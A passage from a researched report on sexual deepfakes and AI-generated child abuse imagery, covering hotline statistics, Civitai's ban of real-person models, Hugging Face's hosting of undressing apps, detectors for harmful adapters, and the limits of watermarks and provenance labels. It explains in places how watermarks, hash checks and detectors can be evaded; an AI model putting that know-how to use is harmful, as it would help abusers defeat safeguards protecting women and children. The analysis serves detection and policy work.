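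Without Amazon's reports, between 330,000 and 400,000 remain, depending on the rounding, which is still five or six times the 2024 figure. A little over 7,000 reports clearly involve someone making or possessing AI-generated CSAM, about 0.5 per cent of the total including Amazon's.

The earlier figures have problems too. The 4,700 for 2023 is artificially low because NCMEC gave companies a way to mark files as AI-generated only in October of that year. Companies have made little use of the option. By the end of 2025 they had marked about 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC staff had identified more than 158,000 among the files they received. US law requires online companies to report child abuse material they know about but doesn't require them to look for it. The totals therefore depend on how hard companies search, and a single company's decision to scan its training data can outweigh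 everything else in the table.

Companies also can't report what happens on a private computer. A company can describe a user uploading a file and typing a prompt only if it was running the tool. The CyberTipline is therefore best at detecting misuse of AI on servers, and it misses an offender who runs an open model at home until a picture reaches a service that checks images. No comparable total exists for adults, because no law requires companies to send NCII to a central hotline.

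NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

### How much comes from open models?

Nobody can say what percentage of harmful images were made with modified models. Image files sometimes contain data naming the model and adapter that produced them, but users can remove it, and the published hotline totals don't break images down by model.

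The evidence against open models is strongest for organised offenders. *Harm without limits* calls open systems their "tool of choice" because these run offline and refuse nothing. Some dark-web forums warn members not to use company-run models, including Grok, and ban those who try, because they fear the company will keep records. People on these hidden forums worry about the police, and other users may be less careful. But adapters built from images of a particular victim, like those made of Olivia, depend almost entirely on open weights, since the maker has to train the model on illegal material and no company would knowingly allow that on its servers.

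For people acting on impulse, easy access to a tool matters more than open weights. The clearest evidence is the Grok episode of late December 2025 and January 2026, which has since led to lawsuits. xAI kept Grok's weights private, yet at the peak people used it to make thousands of sexualised images an hour, without a derivative model or an adapter. The company had earlier chosen to let its video generator produce sexual content. OpenAI had the same power to refuse requests to DALL-E 2 and made serious use of it, and that model has no comparable record of abuse.

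The episode also exposed a weakness in the search-count method. In November 2025, weeks before the abuse began, Kamachee and colleagues had applied their Reddit searches to Grok's video generator for comparison. It scored 0.58, well below Wan, which suggested that people used it mostly for other things. The score wasn't wrong about the video generator, but the later abuse involved a different feature, image editing. The score didn't indicate what would happen when a great many people had an easy tool for altering photographs of others.

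The customers of nudify businesses and hosted apps fall between the careful offender and the Grok user. When such a service runs an open model, the harm depends on both the developer who released the weights and the operator who doesn't filter requests, so it would be arbitrary to blame either one for all of it. Without open models, some of these customers would have found a lax closed service instead, as Grok's users did.

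## What happens when a model-sharing platform bans harmful models?

When a model-sharing platform bans a model, the file becomes harder to find and use, but people who have already downloaded it still have it. The best-documented case is Civitai, which removed tens of thousands of models of real people in 2025, mainly because it was losing its card payment processors. Within two months, its users had moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face.

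### What Civitai used to allow

By November 2024, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). The platform forbade sexual images of real people but let users share models of their faces and models built for particular sex acts.

In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Maiberg (2025) describes how easily people combined the two kinds on their own computers or on rented servers and posted the results on other sites. Civitai's rule covered pictures made or posted on Civitai, so it did not apply to these.

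Civitai had more control over the image generator that ran on its own site. It began blocking prompts that paired a celebrity's name with sexual terms on the day 404 Media published an earlier investigation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML introduce radical new measures to stop abuse*. Users complained about a new filter on adult images in general. A notice soon said that Civitai had found a possible new computing partner and that adult generation "could be back as soon as tomorrow".

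### Paying strangers for a likeness

In late 2023 Civitai introduced bounties. A user described the model or picture they wanted, and others competed for a reward in Buzz, a site currency sold at 1,000 to the dollar. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, many early requests were for models or pictures of celebrities and influencers, nearly all of them women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

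Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They counted a request as adult if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or above. GPT-4.1 sorted the other 2,752 by theme, and a person checked every request it labelled as being for a real individual. About 62% of all bounties asked for an adapter, which other people could keep using after the requester had paid for it. Almost half involved adult content. Real people were the subject of 323 bounties (7%), 289 of them for women.

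Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but that figure is probably too low. GPT-4.1 refused to process very explicit pictures, so the researchers gave it only the title and description for the 2,095 requests already rated as adult. It would have missed any request whose example photographs were the only sign of a real person. Requesters also had good reason to ask for just the face, since they could add nudity elsewhere.

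The rewards were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, though some requesters seem to have paid extra outside the system. A fifth of the people who asked for depictions of real individuals posted 56% of those requests.

Civitai had two rules for such requests and enforced neither consistently. The first was a notice on some bounties saying that users could make only non-sexual, non-commercial pictures of the person. It was missing from about 43 of the 299 requests that weren't openly sexual and from 10 of the 24 that were. The other 14 openly sexual requests carried the notice but were still on the site. In August 2024, Civitai banned bounties for real people altogether. Ghosh and colleagues report that requests continued and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. Some of those may have been old pages that nobody had deleted, and their presence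 doesn't show how many requests the ban deterred.

### The ban of May 2025

That October, Civitai (2025) wrote that payment processors had told it in January to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. It first tried smaller concessions. In the spring, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned depictions of self-harm and several kinds of fetish content, stopped users from earning money from likenesses of real people, and made those likenesses harder to find.

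These concessions didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they had three days left to pay by card. The processor then withdrew a day early, without warning.

On 22 May, the day card payments stopped working, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) gives two reasons. Specialist payment companies would continue talks only if Civitai completed the change that week. Governments were also tightening the law. The United States had just enacted the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, and the European Union's AI Act has provisions on deepfakes.

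Pressure from payment companies explains the timing and breadth of the ban better than the new laws do. The EU had passed its Act the year before, and the American law concerns intimate images, while Civitai also removed fully clothed portraits. Still, the two causes are hard to separate completely, because payment companies presumably watch what legislators do.

Banning models of real people did not restore card payments on Civitai's main site. In October 2025 Civitai could take cards again only on Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content. The January ultimatum had covered all adult content, and the main site had removed only the models of real people. Those models were therefore banned partly because of a broader dispute over adult content. The pressure helped women who object to fake pictures of themselves on this occasion, but a payment processor that objects to all pornography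 has a different aim.

### Why payment companies have leverage, and what crypto does to it

A website needs a payment processor to pass card charges to the customer's bank, and a processor can drop a client without proving that anyone broke the law. According to Civitai, some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high-risk, especially those with adult content from users, "even when it's legal and moderated". Civitai doesn't name the companies, and it has an obvious interest in blaming them.

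But the number of people buying Civitai's Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September, when they had to pay by other means, such as cryptocurrency and gift cards. Some may have left because of the new content rules, but many casual customers evidently won't go to the trouble of buying cryptocurrency.

Cryptocurrency also limits card processors' leverage, because it lets people pay without them. In April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai moved all adult content from its main address to a second site. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, describes the second site as accepting only cryptocurrency. If so, card processors have little leverage over that site's rules, because it has no card customers to lose.

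Card payments also don't directly affect free downloads. When Civitai stopped accepting Buzz earned through activity for adult images, it said the change would discourage "bad actors who rely on free resources" to probe its safety systems. But users could still spend that Buzz on adapter training, which Civitai classed as safe-for-work.

Developers can exert similar pressure. In July 2025 Stability AI changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit output. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would withdraw Stability AI's core models from its own generator a day before the new terms took effect. Civitai complied because it is a known company with a public address, whereas home users can ignore such terms.

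### Where the banned models went

Several Civitai users started an archive of models before the ban, when the platform first mentioned pressure from its payment processor. By late May, over 100 people had joined the archive's chat group. The removals still came sooner than they expected, and one member told the others that "many thousands" of the models could no longer be backed up. In another group, a prolific maker of non-consensual images complained that the removals "really affect me" (Maiberg quotes both).

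By July the archivists had put much of what they saved on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic, whose study of Civitai had covered the previous two years, gave 404 Media a list of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted. A reporter used the list to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The share that survived is higher, because the archivists were still uploading and people will have kept private copies or used other sites.

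The copies were less visible than the originals. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity didn't reveal them because uploaders gave them meaningless names. The uploaders kept an index on a separate website. Hugging Face could have searched for the copies as the reporter did. The researchers' list included a cryptographic hash for each deleted model, which would identify any exact copy.

In July 2025 Hugging Face's rules had the same gap that Civitai had just closed. They forbade sexual content "created without explicit consent" but didn't explicitly forbid a model that only copies a face. Many of the uploads broke even these rules, since their file names described a sexual purpose.

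Kamachee and colleagues write that some of these models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The figure seems to come from Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 news report about models of celebrities. It describes one model, made for sexual images of a young-looking actress, that had been uploaded almost five months earlier, but it doesn't say when anyone first reported the model. The model must have been on Hugging Face since about March, before Civitai announced its ban, so it can't have moved there because of the ban.

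Transformer reported that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article. It then sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, and the company removed some of those models but left others, including a video model of the same actress. The company also hadn't banned the most active uploaders. Its spokesperson said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and asked people to report what they found, but didn't answer when asked whether the company was looking for such models itself. A year later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that models on the platform would still make such images.

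Even the original publisher of a model can't withdraw it. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the Hugging Face page where most people got Stable Diffusion 1.5. Software that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until users pointed it elsewhere. Other people soon uploaded copies, including one to Hugging Face, and the thousands of adapters built for the model worked with those copies as before.

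Fewer sites were also willing to host the banned models, because payment companies were pressuring Civitai's competitors too. One competitor, Tensor.Art, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It appears to have moved adult content to a separate paid service in November 2025, much as Civitai did later. Hugging Face, where many of the models ended up, is mainly a general repository of AI models and data and doesn't depend on selling adult images.

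### The rules and the models in 2026

The table gives the latest rules on record for the three platforms, with dates because their policies have changed or may change again.

| Platform | Models of real people | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Banned since May 2025, including clothed portraits and fan art of film characters | On a separate site since April 2026; sexual images of real people banned throughout |
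| Hugging Face | No explicit ban as of July 2025 | Banned if made without the subject's consent or if it involves minors (July 2025) |
| Tensor.Art | Models of celebrities restricted in 2025 | Restricted in 2025, then moved to a separate paid service |

In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words often used as code for abusive models. They found over 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai. They left out Tensor.Art because it was actively moderating such content, which suggests its "temporary" limits had lasted.

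Kamachee and colleagues point out that a search hit doesn't prove a model is abusive. Several of the search words are ordinary ones, and one merely describes a lifelike style. A model whose name contains two of the words may also be counted twice. The two sites' totals aren't comparable, because the researchers searched only adult models on Civitai but all image and video generators on Hugging Face.

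The search is also weak evidence of whether Civitai's ban on real people is working, because none of the seven search words is a person's name. A site could have removed every celebrity model and still returned thousands of hits. The hits do suggest that models specialised in sexual content, the other half of the combination Maiberg described, remain easy to find. Someone who already has a model of a person's face can still get one of these from a large public site.

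### What a ban changes

Before May 2025, someone who wanted a model of an actress could type her name into Civitai, look at sample pictures and download the file. The ban ended that, and it stopped uploaders from gaining attention or money there for their models of real people. People who know about the archive's index can still find the samples and the download link. So the ban mainly makes these models harder to get for newcomers and for people who rely on others' models. It makes no difference to a hobbyist who has already downloaded plenty of them. A teenager using a nudify app probably never visited Civitai, though the business behind the app may have taken its models from there.

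The ban protects private people least. Few of them ever had a ready-made model on Civitai, so someone who wants to target a private person usually has to train a model. Training a model of a classmate now breaks Civitai's rules, but Maiberg doubts that automated systems could recognise a face that isn't famous. People can also train models at home. The hobbyists whom Cui and colleagues observed in early 2026, well after the ban, mostly took requests for people who weren't celebrities.

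All of these counts are of models or requests, and nobody has shown how many fewer abusive images people made because of the ban. The best evidence that it had some effect is that users complained, failed to save many of the models, and put some effort into restoring the others. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) added a note to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcoming the ban. They expected it to remove all of the nearly 35,000 models they had studied, though it could remove them only from Civitai.

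### Fan art and lawful adult work

Civitai's ban covers every depiction of a real person "regardless of context or rating". In its announcement, Civitai gives the example of fan art of Indiana Jones, which is banned because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Most fans who made portraits of an actor had done nothing wrong. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face were of Vladimir Putin, and people might well want those for satire.

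Civitai accepted much of this criticism. It called the decision frustrating and defended the value of likeness content, but argued that it had to comply to stay open to the public and let creators earn money. It also said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might one day allow some likeness models to return.

Verifying consent would be difficult. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties in which the requester claimed to be asking for pictures of themselves or their spouse. In one case, other users questioned the request, and the requester replied that the woman in the example pictures was his wife. Nobody on the site could check this, and she had no way to confirm or deny it.

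There is still a good case for the broad ban on likenesses. For more than two years, Civitai had tried a narrower rule that allowed likenesses of real people but prohibited nude images of them. It failed because people made the images elsewhere, and a platform that only shares files can't control what people do with them afterwards.

The case for removing adult content in general is much weaker, at least as a way of protecting real people. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reports that in September 2026 pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service through which fans pay artists, suspended sexual and violent fiction, including posts that were years old, and named payment processors as the cause. Fiction about invented characters has no real victim for a suspension to protect. Payment companies got Civitai to act after years of reporting and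 complaints had not, but they are protecting their own business, and what they prohibit need not depend on consent.

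## Can a platform find harmful models and apps before someone reports them?

A platform can look for harmful models itself instead of waiting for a reporter or a victim to point them out. How much it could find and how much harm it could then prevent depend on whether people download a model or use it as an app on the platform's servers.

A platform deciding whether to offer a model for download can check the file, but it has to judge from the file what people might do with the model. When a platform hosts an app, every photograph, request and finished picture passes through its computers. It can refuse a request, check a picture before the user sees it, or shut the app down. It can also correct its mistakes, because an improved filter applies to every later request.

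### The audit of Hugging Face's apps

The July 2026 audit by AI Forensics looked at the apps' code, the models behind them and what people asked for. To study the code, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps in each of 14 categories. They then had a language model read the source code of the apps that produce images or video, of which there were nearly 500, according to Senator Hassan's Joint Economic Committee letter. About 3% of these apps checked the pictures they produced, typically with the filter bundled with Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

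The researchers then tested nine models that powered the highest-ranked image-editing apps. They gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a single, plainly worded request, "Same pose, same face, but topless". Seven produced a topless image of her. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

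To find out what people wanted from such apps, AI Forensics published its own image-editing apps, which it didn't present as sexual. The apps recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classed 73% of these, about 790, as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about three in five of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and women were the target in 95% of these cases. About 50 of the sexual requests concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people such as celebrities.

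Nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests, because AI Forensics recorded no accounts or internet addresses. It removed duplicates, but someone who gets an error message may well reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count as a separate request. A few persistent users could account for a large share, though the 33 languages suggest more than a handful of people. How many of the pictures showed real people is also unclear.

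AI Forensics calls the 73% a lower bound because it didn't market its apps for sexual use. That is reasonable for apps that openly offer nudity. For ordinary image editors, the figure could be too high because of repeated attempts and because someone who only wants to remove a background has many other tools.

The automatic sorting adds some uncertainty, because the researchers checked a sample of the requests by hand but published no error rate. Reading an app's source code can also miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as in an outside service the app calls. The most-liked apps aren't a random sample of the 1.5 million on Hugging Face, though they are probably a better guide to what people use. None of this affects the test of the nine models, which is simple enough for Hugging Face to repeat.

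### Hugging Face's reply and the scanner

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how widely developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. In her letter, Hassan asked whether the company had tried. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

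The company's objection has some merit, because each app is written by an outside developer who can choose how it takes in text and returns pictures. But *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note from AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), reports that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing apps use Gradio, an open-source toolkit for building AI demos. Other software can usually send requests to a Gradio app automatically.

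Bouchaud and Faddoul used this to build a prototype scanner that looks for apps that will undress the person in a picture. It tests the apps themselves, so it doesn't need to monitor their users. The method must check whether the resulting picture is sexual and whether the face still matches the one in the original. The face check is needed because a sexual picture that shows no identifiable person isn't NCII. Open-source software for each check already exists.

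The scanner found "multiple" apps that would undress people, but the note doesn't give a number or an error rate. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and nudity detectors can miss pictures that sexualise a clothed person. The method also misses apps that make pictures of celebrities without an uploaded photograph. An app's owner can change its code after it passes a test, so a platform would have to keep testing. Even so, the prototype weakens the argument that finding these apps is technically impossible. Hugging Face could find and remove many of the worst ones without reading users' requests.

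A platform could also screen requests. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small model that estimates the risk that an editing request would sexualise a real person. The model has about 270 million parameters, so a platform could add it to a free demo without slowing the demo much. Its training data included about 1,000 risky requests that the developers generated with Grok 4.5 after large open-weight models declined to help.

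The makers tested it on 971 requests, 70 of them risky, and report accuracy of about 99%. That figure is flattering because a filter that let everything through would have scored 93%. The F1 score of about 0.92 is more useful because it combines the share of risky requests caught with the share of flagged requests that were risky. If the errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, the model missed about six of the 70 risky requests and wrongly flagged about six of the 901 safe ones.

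According to the model card, results on real requests will differ. The model can't see the photograph, was trained mostly on English, and treats requests about men and women differently. Its main weakness is that app developers have to choose to install it, and its page showed 28 downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face would probably prevent much more misuse if it required every image-editing app it hosts to include some check.

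### Labels and file hashes

The easiest way to check a downloadable file is to read what the uploader wrote about it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected the descriptions and training records of 63,288 image adapters on one large platform. Only 21% had a detailed training record. Another 45% came from software that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also write whatever they like in a description, so a harmless description doesn't show that the adapter is harmless.

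A platform doesn't need sophisticated detection to find harmful tools when uploaders are open about their purpose. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported on tools explicitly intended for making fake nudes of American politicians. Hugging Face's enforcement was still in question that November, after its sale to Nvidia. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the platform had removed one text model marketed for cyberattacks but left up many models with tags showing that their safeguards were gone.

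A platform can also compare each upload's cryptographic hash with those of banned models, as Hugging Face could have done with the banned models from Civitai. This is fast and almost never flags the wrong file, since two different files practically never share a hash. But a hash list can't catch a new model, and even a trivial change to a known one gives it a new hash. *Evaluation without Generation* describes a way to rescale an adapter's weights without changing its behaviour, which would defeat an exact match. Hashes therefore work best against people who re-upload archives in bulk without altering each file.

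### Inspecting the weights without making a picture

To find a harmful model that nobody has reported or labelled, a platform has to examine the model itself. Auditors normally do this by asking the model for harmful pictures and looking at the results. Testing for CSAM this way may be a crime in the United States and elsewhere, even if the attempt fails. An earlier method avoided generating anything, but it needed a few example images of the suspected content, which would also be unlawful for CSAM.

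*Evaluation without Generation*, by researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, gets round this with a method called Gaussian probing. The auditor adds the suspect adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. As the model removes noise step by step, the auditor records the activity in one or more of its inner layers. In the simplest version, the adapter's fingerprint is the average

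Φ = (1/mT) · Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ),

where Hₜ(νⱼ) is the layer's activity at step t for the noise sample νⱼ, T is the number of steps and m the number of samples. The auditor never converts the model's internal state into a picture. A simple classifier, trained on the fingerprints of adapters whose content is already known, then judges the new one.

The test of Gaussian probing used 126 adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM, of which 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for a version of Flux. These adapters stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The test also included about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai for comparison. Gaussian probing caught all 126 CSAM adapters. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for Flux, where security and computing limits meant using 4 noise samples instead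 of 512. It also flagged roughly 2 to 4% of the adult adapters, though some of those may have been trained on abuse images.

The July 2026 announcement of this work, carried by WebWire as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports "100 percent accuracy" and doesn't mention the false alarms. The samples were also small. If the method missed 15% of CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a test on 18 of them would still catch every one about 5% of the time. The paper itself doesn't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

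Africa and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation and doesn't run the model. In the simplest case, an adapter changes a weight matrix by ΔW = γwaᵀ, where a is the input cue that triggers the change, w is what the adapter adds to the image generation process, and γ is its strength. For any input x, the result is γ(aᵀx)w, so the cue and the strength affect only how much of w the adapter adds. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition recovers the direction of w from ΔW. Joining these directions across layers gives a fingerprint that an ordinary computer can calculate.

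No one has tried this test on a CSAM adapter. The researchers used harmless stand-ins, mainly 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children. The classifier scored 0.993 at separating the three groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task. When the researchers applied the age classifier to 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects such as birds and textures, it made no confident mistakes. It still recognised most of the child adapters when the training had hidden the subject behind a trigger word.

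However, an adapter trained on children's faces is usually lawful, since a parent might make one from family photographs. A platform would need to detect children and sexual content together, which the study didn't test. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the test, and withheld the details.

A third proposal, from the University of Bristol, leaves experiments to future work and gives no error rates. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining four methods: analysing a model's embeddings (its numerical representations of content), classifying the trajectories it follows, inspecting its parameters, and encoding the network itself. The paper has the same title as a brief from CameraForensics, a Bristol company.

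All these methods check what a single file has learned. *Evaluation without Generation* explicitly excludes harm that comes from combining adapters or merging models. This is a serious gap for adult NCII, because an adapter that teaches only a face contains nothing sexual to detect, and the sexual model someone combines it with may be lawful.

### False alarms when harmful files are rare

When a platform checks many files and few are harmful, even a test with a small error rate can flag more harmless files than harmful ones. Suppose a site holds a million adapters, 100 of which offenders made for CSAM, and a test catches all 100. The true number of such adapters on public sites is unknown. The first two error rates below are illustrative, and the third is the Flux result for ordinary adapters.

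| Harmless adapters wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 4.21% | about 42,100 | 0.2% |

At a 1% error rate, 99 of every 100 flagged adapters would be harmless. Deleting every flagged adapter would punish about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong, and reporting those people to the police would be worse. Human reviewers can't settle doubtful cases by running the adapter, because the law that made the test necessary also prohibits that. They would have to rely on the description, the uploader's history and other files, or ask an organisation with legal authority to investigate.

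A second test would help. If two tests each had a 1% error rate and made independent mistakes, only about 100 harmless adapters would fail both, and half of the remaining flags would be correct. Real tests tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Africa and colleagues found that their fingerprint and Gaussian probing work slightly better together than either alone, which suggests that their errors differ at least partly.

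Checking files as they arrive is also much easier than searching a whole library. The 231,000 Civitai models in Wagner and Cetinic's collection accumulated over about two years, or roughly 300 a day. A 1% error rate would mean about three false alarms a day, few enough for a person to investigate each one while the platform holds back the file. This check would miss adapters that offenders trade only on private forums.

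On hosted apps, by contrast, abusive requests are common, if AI Forensics' log is typical. With roughly the same error rates as in its own test, Hugging Face's small screening model would have caught about 600 of the log's 655 requests to sexualise someone and wrongly blocked about two of the roughly 290 that weren't sexual. It would surely do worse in practice, given the log's 33 languages, but users could reword any harmless request it blocked.

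## What can watermarks and provenance labels show about an image from an open model?

A content platform or police analyst usually has only the image file to examine. A valid provenance mark in that file is good evidence that an AI tool made or altered the image. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that the image is genuine, especially for images from altered open models, because the people who make them control the software that would add the mark.

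### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as the date and the type of camera. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a digital signature that exposes changes. Companies present it to the public as Content Credentials.

A program that supports C2PA writes a list of statements about the picture, such as which AI tool generated it and when, and adds a cryptographic hash of the picture. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold, and attaches the signed list to the file with a certificate identifying the signer. Software that later opens the file checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If anyone has changed the picture or the statements, the check fails. An editing program that supports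 the standard can add a new signed list that refers to the old one, which preserves the picture's history.

The signature reveals tampering but can't stop anyone from deleting the whole list, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out. People also regularly remove the list by accident, because a screenshot is a new file without it and content platforms often discard metadata when they compress an upload.

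Signing also works poorly on a home computer, because a program that signs pictures locally needs the private key on the user's machine, where the user could copy it and sign false statements. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the key there. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary set of commitments for AI companies, asks signatories to keep their keys confidential but makes an exception for local use.

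### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, so it can survive the loss of the metadata. In a common design, one neural network makes tiny changes across the picture that encode a message of, say, 48 bits, and a second network learns to read the message back. The detector counts how many bits match the expected message. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches by chance about half the time. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, the chance that it wrongly flags an unmarked picture is

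P = Σᵢ₌₄₁⁴⁸ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about three in ten million. The mark can lose seven bits before the detector misses it. Cropping, compression and colour filters may each damage a few bits, so a mark that survives one repost may not survive several rounds of editing. Accepting fewer matches would catch more damaged marks but also cause more false alarms.

Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, which is mainly about text, discuss a 2024 proof that no watermark can resist every capable attacker. The proof assumes that the attacker can make small changes and judge whether the result is still good. They add that the proof doesn't make every watermark in use worthless. For images, *AI Watermarking* (2026) cites research proving that generative AI can remove invisible marks, and anyone who runs an open image model already has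 generative AI.

The EU's code and California's law both call for free detection tools, which a person trying to remove a mark could use to check whether they had succeeded. To limit this risk, the code also calls for security controls where open access to a detector would endanger the marking technique.

Many watermarks come from separate code that runs after the model generates the image. Someone running the model on their own computer can skip that step, unlike someone using a company's server. For example, Stable Diffusion's original code included a watermarking step, but anyone could avoid it by running the model with other software. For open models, this kind of watermark is as easy to avoid as a bundled safety filter.

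### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can instead train the model to produce pictures that already carry a watermark. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) did this by altering the decoder, the last stage of many image models, which turns their internal representation into pixels. The researchers could still identify the source of a picture with over 90% accuracy after cropping away nine-tenths of it.

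In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, published the following year, Hu and colleagues removed the mark by further training the decoder, the part of the model that held it, without making the pictures look worse. People who train an adapter on a new face or style usually leave the decoder alone, so this kind of mark would probably survive most hobbyists' changes, though it wouldn't survive a deliberate effort to retrain or replace the decoder.

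*AuthenLoRA* (2025) describes a way to watermark an adapter by adding the watermark to its training pictures. The adapter learns the watermark along with the style, and a separate decoder reads the watermark from the pictures the adapter makes. The researchers found that the layers people normally change when training an adapter were slow to learn the watermark, because those layers deal more with overall style than with fine texture. The method is meant for artists who want credit for their adapters, so someone making an adapter for abuse would have no reason to use it.

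Hobbyists might reject a watermarked base model if the watermark made it worse to work with, but the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't have to. *Cert-LAS* (2026), whose watermark is meant to prove who owns a model, further trained a watermarked version of Stable Diffusion in three common ways. In the sample images, the model still learned new subjects and drew them well. These images don't show how much of the watermark remained after the training.

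| Kind of mark | Can a home user skip it? | After ordinary editing and reposting | After further training of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Yes | Often lost | Unaffected, because other software adds it |
| Watermark added after generation | Yes | Often survives, but repeated edits wear it down | Unaffected, because other software adds it |
| Watermark trained into the weights | Only by altering the model | Often survives, but repeated edits wear it down | May survive an ordinary adapter, but deliberate retraining has removed it |

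A trained-in mark would therefore be the most useful of the three for open models, because users who gave it no thought would keep marking their images. But like any new safeguard, it can't affect models already in circulation.

### What a missing mark tells a platform

Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform receives 1,000 images, half of them synthetic. Of the synthetic ones, 60% come from services that mark their output, and 80% of those marks survive until upload. The platform then finds marks on 500 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 240 images. Of the 760 images with no mark, 260 are synthetic.

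So about 34% of the unmarked images are synthetic. Before checking for marks, the platform would have put the chance at 50%, so the missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. In general, if p is the share of images that are synthetic, m the share of those that start with a mark, and s the share of marks that survive, the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic is

p(1 − ms) / (1 − pms).

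The result is worse for abusive images from altered models. Most people who make these images either run the model at home or use a nudify service that has little reason to mark its output. If only 4% of the synthetic images start with a mark and half of those marks survive, only 2% of the images will still carry one.

| | Ordinary images | Abusive images, mostly from altered models |
|---|---|---|
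| Synthetic, out of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Marked when made | 300 | 20 |
| Still marked at upload | 240 | 10 |
| Unmarked images | 760 | 990 |
| Synthetic share of the unmarked images | 34% | 49.5% |

In the second case, the platform can infer almost nothing from the missing mark. But people may judge abusive images by what they have learned from ordinary ones. As more companies mark their output, an unmarked picture of a street or a politician will become more likely to be genuine. A woman who says that a nude picture of her is fake may then not be believed by a head teacher or an employer who has run it through a detector and found no mark. Delbianco and colleagues warn of the same mistake with text, where a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it.

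A mark can also mislead when it is present. An AI editor may add a valid mark to a photograph of real people and a real event. With child abuse images, an analyst who took the mark as proof that the image was AI-generated might stop looking for a child who needs help.

### Deception and violation

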